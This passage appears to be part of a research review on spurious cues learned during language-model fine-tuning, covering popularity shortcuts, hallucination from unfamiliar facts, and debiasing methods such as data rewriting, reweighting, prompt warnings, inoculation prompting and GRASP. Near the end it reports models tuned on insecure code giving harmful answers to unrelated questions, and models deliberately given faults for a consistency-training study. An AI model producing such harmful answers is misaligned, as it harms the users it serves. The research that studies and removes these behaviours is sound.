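The signal was much weaker in the base models. Gupta and colleagues gave these models the same prompts and tried to predict from their activations which cues the tuned model would follow. In the four families other than Qwen, adding the cue to the questions raised the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.09.

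The developers of OLMo 2 released a version of the model after each stage of training, so the change can be traced to a stage. Among questions the model could answer without a cue, it followed the cue on 5.3% before SFT and 57.7% after. The later stages barely changed the internal signal. This is good evidence that the change happens during SFT in that model, but it doesn't show that spurious cues in the SFT data caused it, because SFT also teaches a model the chat format and gives it practice in using everything in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues note that separating such explanations would require controlled fine-tuning.

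Another way to look for the source of a bias is to swap whole instruction datasets between models. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) studied human-like reasoning errors in tuned models but left open whether the errors came from pretraining, tuning or both. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) takes two pretrained models and also tunes each on the instruction data originally used for the other, which gives four combinations to compare on 32 cognitive biases. The likelier source is whichever the most similar models share, the pretraining or the instruction data. The method would miss a cue that both instruction datasets contain, which could happen because many collections include FLAN or the older datasets it was built from.

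Pretraining and fine-tuning have also become harder to separate. Qwen2.5's base model followed cues more often than its tuned version did. This may be because, as Gupta and colleagues point out, its developers used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. OLMo 2's base model was already trained on FLAN during mid-training, so comparing it with the tuned version could understate how much FLAN's cues affect the model.

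## What happens when the tuning data is about little-known facts

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) found in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* that tuning on little-known facts can teach a model to answer from the type of question and neglect whom the question is about. Asked for a little-known chemist's occupation, the model may say "actor", a common answer to such questions, even though it learned the right answer in pretraining. Adding questions about obscure people to keep a model from guessing famous names can therefore teach it a different shortcut.

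A fact is "little-known" here if the subject of the question is little-known. Few people look up Edwin Wallock on Wikipedia, so the fact that he was an actor counts as little-known, even though "actor" is a very common answer. The celebrity shortcut depends instead on how famous the answer is.

### The simulation

Ghosal and colleagues write a fact as a subject s, a relation r and an answer a, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). The model sees facts as statements in pretraining and as questions in tuning, so tuning has to teach it to answer questions using what it learned from statements.

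The researchers first pretrained a small model on an artificial language with one token for each subject, relation and answer. Some subjects appeared far more often than others, as in real text. For tuning, they replaced the relation token with a new token, p_r, which stands for the wording of a question. Every fact in the tuning and test data had already appeared in pretraining.

Tuning on the most common subjects gave 10% better accuracy than tuning on the least common. The model could complete the original statements about both groups, so it had learned the rare facts too. The accuracy gap shrank with longer pretraining and grew when the subjects' frequencies were more unequal, which suggests that the model had stored the rare facts less firmly.

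### Fact salience and the attention threshold

To explain this result, Ghosal and colleagues analyze a transformer, the standard design for language models, with a single layer. Each token t has a vector φ(t), and a matrix W_V turns that vector into scores for the possible next tokens. The salience of a fact is the score that the subject alone gives to the right answer:

S(s,r,a) = φ(a)ᵀ W_V φ(s)

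The question token p_r also gives each answer a score. The model adds the two sets of scores, weighted by the attention it pays to each token. These weights, Att_s and Att_r, add up to 1. Let d be the difference between the question token's score for its favorite answer and its score for the right one. If no score is negative, the model fails to give the right answer whenever

Att_s ≤ Att_r · d / S, which is the same as Att_s ≤ d / (S + d)

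Suppose the question "What is this person's occupation?" gives "actor" a score of 3 and "chemist" a score of 1, so d is 2. One chemist is well known, with a salience of 8, and another is little known, with a salience of 3. Neither name adds anything to the score for "actor".

| Attention to the name | Well-known chemist: "chemist" / "actor" | Little-known chemist: "chemist" / "actor" |
|---|---|---|
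| 50% | 4.5 / 1.5 | 2.0 / 1.5 |
| 30% | 3.1 / 2.1 | 1.6 / 2.1 |
| 10% | 1.7 / 2.7 | 1.2 / 2.7 |

The model stops recalling the little-known fact when attention to the name falls to 40%, and the well-known fact when it falls to 20%. Both facts are still stored in the value matrix W_V, which hasn't changed.

Ghosal and colleagues also prove that a fact's salience grows at least in proportion to how often the fact appears in pretraining, provided that its subject doesn't appear too often with other facts. A famous person can therefore have little-known facts, but their main experiments use the subject's page views as a stand-in for salience.

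### Which examples move attention away from the name

During tuning, each example changes the attention weights in proportion to s_rel − p_rel, where

s_rel = (φ(a) − f)ᵀ W_V φ(s)

p_rel = (φ(a) − f)ᵀ W_V φ(p_r)

and f is the model's current probability for each answer. The two quantities measure how much the name and the question token would each help to correct the model's error. If the name would help more, its attention rises. Otherwise, attention moves to the question token. That token occurs in every question of the same type, so a single example changes the attention paid to all subjects, including those outside the tuning data.

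With only two possible answers, the difference simplifies to

s_rel − p_rel = (1 − p)(name's lead − question's lead)

Here p is the probability of the right answer, and a lead is the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's score. The table uses the same question as before, with attention split evenly.

| Tuning example | Name's lead | Question's lead | 1 − p | Push toward names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
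| Well-known actor | 8 | 2 | 0.007 | +0.04 |
| Little-known actor | 1 | 2 | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Little-known chemist | 1 | −2 | 0.62 | +1.87 |

The example about the well-known actor pushes attention toward names only weakly, because the model already gets it right. If attention to names fell to 10%, that push would be +0.41, compared with −0.13 from the example about the little-known actor. A moderate share of well-known facts in the tuning data can therefore stop the decline in attention to names.

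The third row qualifies the usual summary of the theory. Training on a little-known chemist shifts attention toward names, because the question alone suggests the wrong answer. In this small case, the harm comes from obscure subjects with typical answers. With a full vocabulary, the question also helps rule out words that aren't occupations, so some obscure subjects with unusual answers could still do harm.

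### Results on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B

The cleanest experiment uses three kinds of question from PopQA. Ghosal and colleagues kept only the questions with the most common answer of each kind: "USA" for countries, "soccer" for sports and "actor" for occupations. They split these questions by the subject's page views. The better-known half includes the actor Vanessa Angel, with 157,667 views, and the lesser-known half includes Wallock, with 68. Both halves have the same answers, and those answers are wrong for every test question.

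The model tuned on the better-known half reached an accuracy of 44.5%, compared with 37.4% for the model tuned on the lesser-known half and 20.1% for the untuned model. The two tuned models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test subjects, and the gap appeared as less popular subjects were included. A match in popularity between the tuning and test data can't explain the gap, because it would give the model tuned on the lesser-known half an advantage on obscure subjects.

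In both tuning sets, the type of question completely determines the answer. Even so, tuning on the better-known half more than doubled accuracy on questions where that cue is always wrong, though some of the gain must come from learning the format. The study doesn't report how many of the errors were "USA", "soccer" or "actor", which would be the most direct sign of the shortcut. It does show that Llama attended less to the subject's name after tuning on the lesser-known half.

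On ordinary data, tuning on the better-known half of the questions beat tuning on the lesser-known half by 7 points on MMLU, 6 on PopQA and 4 on EntityQuestions, a set of questions generated from Wikipedia facts. The MMLU test used only history questions, ranked by the pretrained model's loss instead of page views. On these questions, Llama scored 61.4% after tuning on the better-known ones, 58.8% on all of them and 55.6% on the lesser-known ones. On the other two datasets, tuning on a random half worked almost as well as tuning on the better-known half, as the theory predicts for a mixture.

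### Facts the model has never learned

Real tuning data also contains facts that the model didn't learn in pretraining. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted the questions in EntityQuestions into categories by how reliably Google's PaLM 2-S model could answer them before tuning. They gave the model ten prompts for each question and sampled extra answers at random. They then tuned copies of the model, each on a single category. The table gives accuracy in percent, first at the best stopping point and then after 50 passes through the data.

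| Tuning questions the model had answered correctly | All test questions | Test questions it had always answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 40.5 / 40.0 | 98.7 / 98.4 |
| Sometimes | 43.6 / 43.2 | 98.4 / 97.5 |
| Only in random samples | 39.2 / 35.4 | 95.0 / 73.5 |
| Never | 37.5 / 25.8 | 95.6 / 55.8 |

The model learned unknown facts slowly, and most of the harm came only after it had learned them. If training stopped early, removing the unknown facts from mixed datasets made almost no difference. The facts in the third row are probably closest to Ghosal and colleagues' little-known facts, since the model has some memory of them.

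Facts that the model sometimes got right were better tuning data than the best-known facts, mainly because they improved its answers to similar test questions. This need not conflict with Ghosal and colleagues' result. These two categories make up 47% of EntityQuestions, so a better-known half would probably contain many facts from both.

The harm also spread to types of question that weren't in the tuning data. Training a model on the locations of unknown places could damage its answers about who founded a company, though the estimated effect was less than half as large as on the types in the tuning data. The one-layer theory doesn't explain this spread, because each type of question has its own token.

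In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied how language models answer questions about unfamiliar facts. They expected a model to learn one "blind guess" for such questions, the distribution of answers that gives the lowest average loss on the unfamiliar tuning examples. To test this, they tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU questions whose correct answers were always B or C if the question was unfamiliar, but were spread equally across all four letters if it was familiar. As new questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved toward an even split between B and C. On familiar questions, it still favored the correct letter.

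They got a similar result by changing the answers to unfamiliar TriviaQA questions to "I don't know". The model then gave that reply mainly to unfamiliar questions. When they instead changed the answers to the same number of randomly chosen questions, how often the model replied "I don't know" no longer depended on familiarity.

For the celebrity shortcut, this suggests that the answers to unfamiliar tuning questions matter most. If those answers are mostly famous people, the model will probably guess a famous person when it doesn't know the answer, even if the whole dataset is balanced. Kang and colleagues didn't vary fame, so this remains a prediction. Obscure answers can also create a bias. Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran (2023), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models*, found that tuned models overused rare names that appeared in the tuning data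 and underused common names that seldom appeared there.

### Newer models

Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, repeated the comparison on newer models. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B with early stopping. For the last two columns, the prompt also included worked examples, some with written-out reasoning.

| Dataset | Tuned on unknown facts | Tuned on known facts | Unknown, with examples | Known, with examples |
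|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | 28.3 | 40.3 | 41.6 | 43.5 |
| PopQA | 31.3 | 36.8 | 39.8 | 38.8 |
| MMLU | 34.9 | 37.5 | 54.8 | 67.6 |

On the first two datasets, examples in the prompt nearly closed the gap or reversed it. The model must therefore have kept much of the knowledge it had failed to use, which fits the idea of suppression. However, Gong and colleagues reported whichever of three prompt sets worked best for the model tuned on unknown facts, which makes its recovery look better. On MMLU, the gap grew with examples in the prompt. The choice of tuning facts mattered little for distant tasks, since models tuned on EntityQuestions differed by only about a point on MMLU.

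Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, controlled what the model knew by inventing 3,000 people and teaching it about 2,000 of them before tuning. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-1.5B and checked key results on models of up to 32 billion parameters. When every tuning question on one attribute, such as a person's university, was about an unknown person, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half. Even a few such questions badly hurt accuracy if the data had no questions on the same attribute about known people.

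Attention to names fell along with accuracy. Adding some known facts at the end of training restored both and worked better than mixing the same facts in throughout. Ghosal and colleagues had suggested trying the opposite order, with obscure facts last.

Dang and colleagues then added a penalty to keep the output of the attention layers close to what it had been before tuning. The penalty greatly reduced errors on the affected attribute and on real Wikipedia questions. But on the Wikipedia questions, attention to names fell further than without the penalty, so lower attention to names can't fully explain the errors.

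### Interference as a rival explanation

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue that new facts overwrite old ones with similar subjects. They tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, then tested it on other facts it had known before. Changing all the weights left accuracy at 78%, compared with 96% after tuning on known facts alone. Changing only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and store many facts, also gave 78%. Changing only the attention layers gave 93%, but that model learned just 1% of the new facts.

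This fits poorly with the attention theory, in which the damage comes from changes to the attention weights. It doesn't refute the theory, because changes in the feed-forward layers can also alter where later layers direct attention. The paper is also inconsistent on this point, since an appendix describes tuning the whole attention block as insufficient to prevent forgetting.

Another experiment taught the model a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Accuracy on known places fell by 38 to 41 points when the invented places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", but by about 4 points when the names were random codes. A random code has no stored connection to any country, so the attention theory seems to predict at least as much harm from the codes. Interference explains the difference better, because the model represents "Bergadena" much as it represents real cities.

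Both mechanisms may operate. Ghosal and colleagues' simulation contained no new facts, and their one-layer model gives every token an independent vector, so similar names can't cause interference between subjects. Kaplan and colleagues, by contrast, studied facts that were new to the model. Interference can also affect famous entities, since facts about highly connected entities are more likely to be corrupted by updates to related facts, according to *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026).

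The effect may be small in ordinary instruction tuning. When Kaplan and colleagues tuned the same model on 15,000 general instructions, its accuracy on facts it had known fell by 7.4 points from its peak but ended only 2.6 points, or about six of the 229 test questions, below where it started. Tuning only on well-known facts has a drawback too, since it cut accuracy on weakly known facts from about 16% to 5% in their main setting.

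### When a passage supplies the answer

All of these experiments require the model to answer from memory or choose among options. When a passage contains the answer, the model may ignore the passage, and well-known facts may then be worse training data than little-known ones. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Goyal and colleagues, which found that tuning on answers a model already knows makes it rely more on memory and less on the supplied text. Reading the passage barely lowers the loss if memory already gives the right answer, but the model needs the passage when the answer is unfamiliar or contradicts what it remembers.

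Many tuning sets give models little practice at using text from the user. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few instructions in three of these sets depended on such text, and suggested that models therefore learn to give it less weight.

The advice to prefer well-known facts therefore applies to questions the model must answer from memory. Sun and colleagues' Scottish Parliament question comes with a passage, so rewriting it around a less famous answer should encourage the model to use the passage. Making the same change to a question without a passage could replace a known fact with an unknown one.

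### Obscure subjects and obscure answers

For questions a model answers from memory, the evidence of harm mostly concerns obscure subjects rather than obscure answers. Ghosal and colleagues' controlled test varied only the subject's fame and kept the answers the same. Kaplan and colleagues varied both the place name and the answer in their invented facts. How much the model forgot depended almost entirely on the place name, and hardly at all on whether the answer was a real country, an invented one or a random code. But they measured how many known facts the model lost, not whether it came to prefer famous answers.

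A dataset could therefore weaken the celebrity shortcut without causing this harm if it asked questions about well-known subjects that have little-known answers, such as the name of a famous physicist's sister. The model would need to have stored those facts firmly, and many page views for the subject don't guarantee that.

None of these studies tested such a dataset. A direct test would pair both famous and obscure subjects with both famous and obscure answers, match the groups on how reliably the model recalls the facts, and ask each question with and without a passage. It would also count how often the wrong answers are famous names, since errors from the celebrity shortcut and errors from forgetting both lower overall accuracy.

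The effect of model size is also uncertain. Gong and colleagues tuned one version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on questions with ordinary names and another on questions with stray symbols added to the names. The first scored 83% and the second 45%, but each was tested on questions in its own format, so the second also had the harder test. With instructions to remove the symbols and reason step by step, they scored 87% and 84%. None of the studies tuned a reasoning model or one of the leading models of 2026.

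## Finding and removing cues

A challenge set can test only for a cue somebody already suspects. In 2024, Du and colleagues published causal-guided active learning, which looks for unsuspected cues in a model's errors. Sun and colleagues build on it by rewriting the training data so that the cues it finds no longer predict the answer. Other methods reweight the training examples, change the prompt, or limit what the model's weights can learn.

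### Searching a model's errors

The search looks for two examples that the model represents in almost the same way, although their correct answers differ. If the model had noticed what makes the answers different, its representations should differ too. Whatever the two representations share is therefore probably a cue. The search has six steps:

1. Record the model's top-layer activations at the last token of each example. Keep pairs of examples with similar activations and different correct answers.
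2. Drop pairs where the model got both examples wrong, since it may have understood neither.
3. Keep pairs where the model gave both examples the same answer and gave the correct answer a low probability in the example it got wrong.
4. Compare the two sets of activations number by number. Where the numbers are close, keep their average, and put zero everywhere else.
5. Compress the results to two dimensions and group the pairs that lie close together.
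6. Show GPT-4 up to 500 pairs from each group, five at a time, and ask what the model seems to be relying on. Keep the most frequent answers.

Llama-2-13B-chat answered "entailment" to both examples in one MNLI pair. It was right about one but wrong about the other, which had the premise "that was robert frost" and the hypothesis "robert frost was a poet". Du and colleagues attribute both answers to word overlap. Attestation bias explains the error at least as well, because only three of the hypothesis's five words occur in the premise and the model has probably memorized that Frost was a poet.

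The search has two weaknesses. First, the model also uses the activations in step 1 to choose its next word, so two examples that get the same answer tend to look similar whatever caused the answer. Second, Du and colleagues set their thresholds to get 10,000 to 30,000 pairs from only 30 to 70 wrongly answered examples, so each error appears in at least 140 pairs on average. Still, warnings based on a fifth of the MNLI data helped the model about as much as warnings based on all of it.

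The table lists the cues the search found. Most of those for the first four tasks come from Sun and colleagues, who ran the search on their fine-tuned model.

| Task | Cues named |
|---|---|
| Inference | Word overlap, similar meaning, similar topic, speculative words such as "perhaps" |
| Paraphrase identification | Word overlap, similar syntax, shared keywords |
| Sentiment analysis | Negative words, complex language, particular words such as "tragic" |
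| Question answering | Popularity of a person or place, social prominence, nationality |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot answers | Position, length, format, specific details or a confident tone |
| Questions that test for stereotypes | Seven of the nine stereotypes in the test |

Some of these cues are hardly spurious. "Tragic" is real evidence of a negative review in many contexts, and paraphrase identification is largely a matter of judging similarity of meaning. The search finds what the model's errors have in common, but a person still has to decide whether that feature should affect the answer.

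The method also needs a standard answer for each example, which rules out tasks such as essay writing. It needs the model's activations too, so outsiders can't run it on a closed model. They can still reuse its findings, though. Du and colleagues found cues in Llama 2 and wrote warnings about them for GPT-4.

### Choosing what to rewrite

Sun and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the original data and run the search on it. They take only the first cue listed for each task: word overlap for inference and paraphrases, negation for sentiment, and popularity for question answering. They then rewrite part of the data and fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the revised dataset.

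The method divides overlap into low, medium and high levels, then uses linear programming, a standard way to minimize a total under fixed constraints, to find the fewest rewrites that balance the labels at every level. The earlier hypothetical dataset, with 300 entailed and 100 non-entailed pairs at high overlap, needs 200 rewrites however they are split between the two labels, but the split changes the resulting data. Moving 200 entailed pairs out of the high level leaves only 100 high-overlap pairs that break the overlap rule, while moving 200 non-entailed pairs in raises that number to 300. Moving pairs out is easier, because a few synonyms will lower the overlap. To move a pair in, the rewriting model has to reuse the premise's words in a sentence that doesn't follow from it. Sun and colleagues don't report which kind of rewrite they used more, or how many they made.

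An older experiment suggests that the harder kind is valuable. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, swapped the subject and object of MNLI hypotheses. For example, they paired "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labeled the pair as not entailed. Adding 1,215 such pairs, about 0.4% of the training set, raised BERT's accuracy on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs from 28% to 73%, while its MNLI score stayed at 84%.

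The benefit extended to some sentence types that the new pairs didn't contain, such as relative clauses, but accuracy on passives reached only 13%. Accuracy fell on HANS pairs where the overlap rule gives the right answer. As a control, Min and colleagues added pairs with scrambled words and random labels. These pairs didn't help, so extra data alone can't explain the improvement.

In Sun and colleagues' method, Llama-3.1-8B rewrites the text, guided by a few examples. To add negation to a positive film review, for instance, it can replace "remembering" with "cannot forget". A program then checks the new word overlap or looks for a negation word. For popularity, the method uses the fine-tuned model itself to check whether the new person or place is well known. After three failed checks, the method abandons the rewrite. These checks cover only the cue, so a rewrite that accidentally changes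 the correct answer can still enter the training data.

### Results of rewriting

Sun and colleagues compare their method with ordinary fine-tuning and with *RAZOR* (2024), another rewriting method. Razor scores every text for likely shortcuts, has a language model rewrite the highest-scoring texts, and keeps rewrites that agree with the label. It assumes that cues are particular words. Its scoring also requires a fixed set of labels, so Sun and colleagues left the question-answering data unchanged when they tested Razor.

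The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs. MRPC is a paraphrase dataset that was not in the training data.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | Llama, Razor | Llama, balanced | Gemma-2-9B, ordinary | Gemma, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (in training) | 84.3 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 76.2 | 75.7 |
| SNLI (transfer) | 71.2 | 72.4 | 75.2 | 63.6 | 65.8 |
| HANS (challenge) | 69.4 | 70.1 | 72.3 | 65.5 | 67.0 |
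| QQP (in training) | 86.3 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 87.0 | 86.5 |
| MRPC (transfer) | 75.3 | 75.0 | 77.4 | 73.4 | 75.4 |
| PAWS (challenge) | 62.2 | 61.9 | 65.3 | 57.1 | 60.5 |
| SQuAD (in training) | 87.8 | 87.8 | 87.9 | 85.8 | 85.5 |
| TriviaQA (in training) | 65.6 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 68.9 | 69.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (transfer) | 86.6 | 86.7 | 87.0 | 84.9 | 85.2 |

Balancing raised scores on every transfer and challenge set for inference and paraphrases, but lowered them by about half a point on MNLI and QQP. The gains are much larger than the variation between runs, whose standard deviation was at most 0.6 points. Gemma also improved with data that Llama had written, so developers may be able to reuse one rewritten dataset for several models. Sentiment scores barely changed, as expected if models seldom use cues in that task.

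Balancing raised Llama's score on HANS modestly, from 69.4% to 72.3%. If overlap caused every error, it determined 61% of the model's answers before balancing and 55% after. Sun and colleagues don't split the scores by label, but they plot the model's confidence in the right answer on HANS's non-entailed pairs, where the overlap rule fails. Very low confidence was much less common after balancing, which suggests that at least part of the gain came from these pairs.

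### Balancing or just rewriting

Rewriting also changes the wording and style of the data, which could improve a model even if the cue remained just as strong. Sun and colleagues did not control for this, which they could have done by having the same model reword the same number of pairs without changing the relation between overlap and label.

Razor is the closest available control for the effect of rewriting itself. It also rewrites data, but it helped less on SNLI and HANS and slightly hurt results on MRPC and PAWS, which suggests that not all rewriting works. However, Razor chooses different texts and changes them differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of balancing.

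Balancing raised Llama's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 44.7% to 52.8%. This gain was bigger than those on HANS and PAWS, even though TruthfulQA doesn't test word overlap. Something else about the rewritten data probably helped the model and may have contributed to the other gains too, which makes a control especially important.

### What the question-answering results imply about popularity

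On Llama, balancing popularity added 0.1 points on SQuAD, 0.2 on TriviaQA and 0.4 on SQuAD 2.0. Even if these gains came entirely from removing the celebrity shortcut, the shortcut would account for only about 3% of the model's errors on SQuAD 2.0 and less than 1% on TriviaQA. Part of the gains may come from rewriting the other tasks, since Razor added 0.1 points on SQuAD 2.0 without changing the question-answering data.

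The simplest explanation is that popularity caused few errors on these tests in the first place. Another is that the shortcut remained, because the most famous candidate can still be right in most questions even when half the correct answers are obscure. A real change may also not show up in the scores, because SQuAD and TriviaQA have the same cues as the training data, and SQuAD 2.0 reuses SQuAD's questions. A model that stopped guessing famous names might therefore lose as many points as it gained.

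The results therefore don't show that popularity was an important shortcut or that the rewriting removed it. Sun and colleagues had no challenge set that could answer either question.

### Balanced data and biased models

Reweighting can balance far more cues at once than rewriting can. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) gave each training example a weight that multiplies its loss. They chose the weights to make each of thousands of words (3,866 in SNLI) as close as possible to equally common under every label.

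The table shows how far, on average, each label's share of the examples containing a given word or word pair is from the share it should have. Zero would mean perfect balance. QNLI is a dataset of question-sentence pairs, labeled by whether the sentence contains the answer to the question.

| Dataset | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
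| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

Reweighting failed on MNLI, where single words were already close to balanced (0.022) and became less so (0.084). On the other three datasets, it made single words more balanced but pairs of neighboring words more predictive. Schwartz and Stanovsky's "not good" example showed how a model can exploit word pairs even when each word is balanced.

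Serrano and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the reweighted data. They took the 50 words most strongly associated with each label and split the test examples containing them by whether the example had the word's usual label. A model that ignores the association should do equally well on both groups. For such a model, the probability of a gap as large as the one observed on SNLI was at most 10⁻²² before reweighting and about 10⁻¹⁴ afterward. On QQP, the evidence of bias also weakened but remained strong. It disappeared only on QNLI, where it had already been weak before reweighting.

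Pretraining could have caused the remaining bias, so the researchers also trained LSTMs, an older type of network, from scratch on the same data. These models were biased on all three datasets, and on QQP the evidence of bias was stronger after reweighting than before.

In SNLI, 2,368 examples with the word "nobody" have the label "contradiction" and only 13 have another label. Balancing the labels for this word alone by reweighting would require giving each of the 13 about 364 times the weight of a contradiction. Training would then strongly favor getting those 13 right, but the model could do so by memorizing them. Rewriting has an advantage here because it can produce new examples that break the pattern.

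The study doesn't show that balancing is useless. Its probabilities measure how certain the bias is, not how large, and a small gap can look overwhelming in a big test set. Some of the gap may also reflect difficult examples or poor labels. SNLI's premises describe photographs, which don't show what anyone's favorite thing is, so hypotheses containing "favorite" are usually labeled neutral. Those with another label may be odd or mislabeled.

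### Replacing one shortcut with another

Removing one cue can also make a model rely more on others. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built datasets with two planted cues and trained BERT to avoid only one of them, a particular word. The other cue was whether both sentences contained the same added phrase.

The table shows the results of giving less weight to examples that the targeted cue would solve. The cue columns give the percentage of answers that agree with the cue, where 50% means the cue has no influence. In each cell, the first number is for ordinary training and the second is for training against the targeted cue.

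| Task | Targeted cue | Hidden cue | Accuracy without either cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling synonyms from antonyms | 90 / 49 | 75 / 100 | 68 / 67 |
| Reasoning with "and" and "or" | 85 / 49 | 64 / 90 | 100 / 100 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 92 / 47 | 73 / 100 | 50 / 51 |

Training against the targeted cue almost eliminated its influence, but the model switched to the hidden cue and got no better at the task. This happened even in the logic task, which BERT could solve perfectly when neither cue was present. Another method, which makes the model less confident on examples the cue would solve, caused much less switching.

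Ravichander and colleagues changed how the model learned from the data rather than rewriting the data, but rewriting carries the same risk. Sun and colleagues balanced only one cue per task and don't report whether the other cues on their list became more or less predictive. Cheng, Li and colleagues designed their tuning data to reduce attestation bias, but it strengthened the word-frequency cue.

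### Warning the model in the prompt

Du and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt stating that a cue such as word overlap is unrelated to the task. They did not retrain their models.

| Model | HANS, plain prompt | HANS, with warning | MNLI, plain prompt | MNLI, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 52.9 | 55.5 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Vicuna-13B | 38.3 | 57.1 | 66.7 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4 | 65.1 | 67.8 | 80.1 | 82.4 |

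For the two open models, a warning based on cues researchers already knew worked almost as well as one based on cues found by automatic search. This suggests that the search can replace prior knowledge of the cue, at least for inference.

The evidence that the warning reduced reliance on overlap is weaker. Scores also rose on MNLI, where following the cue usually helps, so the longer prompt may simply have made the task clearer. This explanation is especially likely for Vicuna, whose original HANS score was lower than a model would get by always following the overlap rule. For Llama, however, nearly all the improvement was on the overlap part of HANS, where its score rose from 56.8% to 65.9%. Its score rose by less than a point on the subsequence part and fell by about two points on the constituent part.

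Llama's HANS score improved more when the worked examples in the prompt were ones the model had previously got wrong because of a cue. The score reached 59.3%, compared with 53.1% with ordinary examples, but Llama's MNLI score fell from 66.1% to 64.1%.

Du and colleagues found that warning a model about more than two cues in a prompt could lower accuracy, even when a warning about each cue helped on its own. PopDebias adjusts the model's probabilities directly instead of using prompts, but it needs a popularity score for every answer option.

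### Asking for the cue during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer fine-tunes the model with an instruction to use the cue, then removes the instruction afterward. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on restaurant reviews scored from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4, and every other review scored from 0 to 2. The test data reversed this pattern.

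In one experiment, the training prompts for Llama 3 8B Instruct included instructions that described the cue, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." With the best instruction, the model recovered most of the accuracy it lost to the cue under ordinary training. A test-time reminder that any review can have any score made little difference. Training instructions about an irrelevant category, such as shoe size, worked much less well, so changing the prompt between training and testing isn't enough to explain the benefit.

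The method works because training has little reason to teach what the prompt already supplies. Wichers and colleagues express this with a simple approximation:

use of the cue after training = use before training + k(T − P)

T is how strongly the training data rewards using the cue, P is how much the untrained model uses it when told to, and k is the share of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose a model normally follows the cue 20% of the time, the data rewards following it 90% of the time, and the instruction alone makes the model follow it 80% of the time. If k is 1, it ends up following the cue 30% of the time instead of 90%. The model still has to read the reviews, because the instruction doesn't distinguish a 3 from a 4.

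The formula implies that an instruction should work better if the untrained model follows it more. In the restaurant experiment, the correlation between how much the untrained model followed an instruction and how well the instruction worked was 0.90. Developers can therefore compare instructions before training.

The main drawback is that somebody has to know the cue and describe it. The instruction's wording can also matter a great deal. In another experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". The restaurant model also became more likely to use the cue when told to. On data without the cue, the instruction caused no significant loss in accuracy.

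Wichers and colleagues didn't test word overlap or answer popularity. A mixture like FLAN would need a different instruction for each dataset, and an instruction to prefer famous answers would have little effect unless the model could judge who is famous.

### Blocking a direction in the weights

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, propose a method that requires no description of the cue. They call it GRASP and published it in May 2026. It begins with an ordinary fine-tune using LoRA, which learns a small update to each of the model's weight matrices. For each matrix, a program finds the single strongest pattern in the update, given by an output direction u and an input direction v. The developer then discards the update and trains again from the beginning, removing this pattern from every gradient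 g:

new g = g − (uᵀ g v) u vᵀ

The second training run can't strengthen the pattern, but anything the pretrained model had already learned along that direction stays.

The strongest pattern is the spurious one only if two conditions hold. The spurious factor must push the weights in the same direction in every example, while the real task pushes them in many different directions. The pretrained model must also predict the factor poorly, because poorly predicted examples produce larger gradients.

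Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets where these assumptions are plausible. One is a set of insecure code, and training on it can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, 4.0% of the model's coherent responses to such questions were harmful, and GRASP reduced this to zero. With GRASP, the model still wrote vulnerable code, the intended task in this experiment, 92.3% of the time, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. When the training data was financial advice from Reddit with a right-wing slant, GRASP cut the model's political drift by more than half.

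Word overlap fits GRASP's assumptions poorly. The cue isn't new to a pretrained model, since Si and colleagues' untuned GPT-3 model already followed overlap more often than entailment. Training examples that break the overlap rule also push the weights in the opposite direction. The strongest pattern in a model tuned on MNLI might therefore be the answer format or part of the task itself. One direction per matrix is also unlikely to capture the many cues in a mixture of datasets. GRASP blocks only new learning, so it couldn't remove attestation bias acquired in pretraining.

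### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training rewards a model for giving similar answers when the prompt or the sampling method changes. It resembles an invariance test used for training, so it might seem a natural way to remove cues. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, June 2026) tested seven versions of it on models deliberately given various faults, including the ambiance cue from the restaurant reviews.

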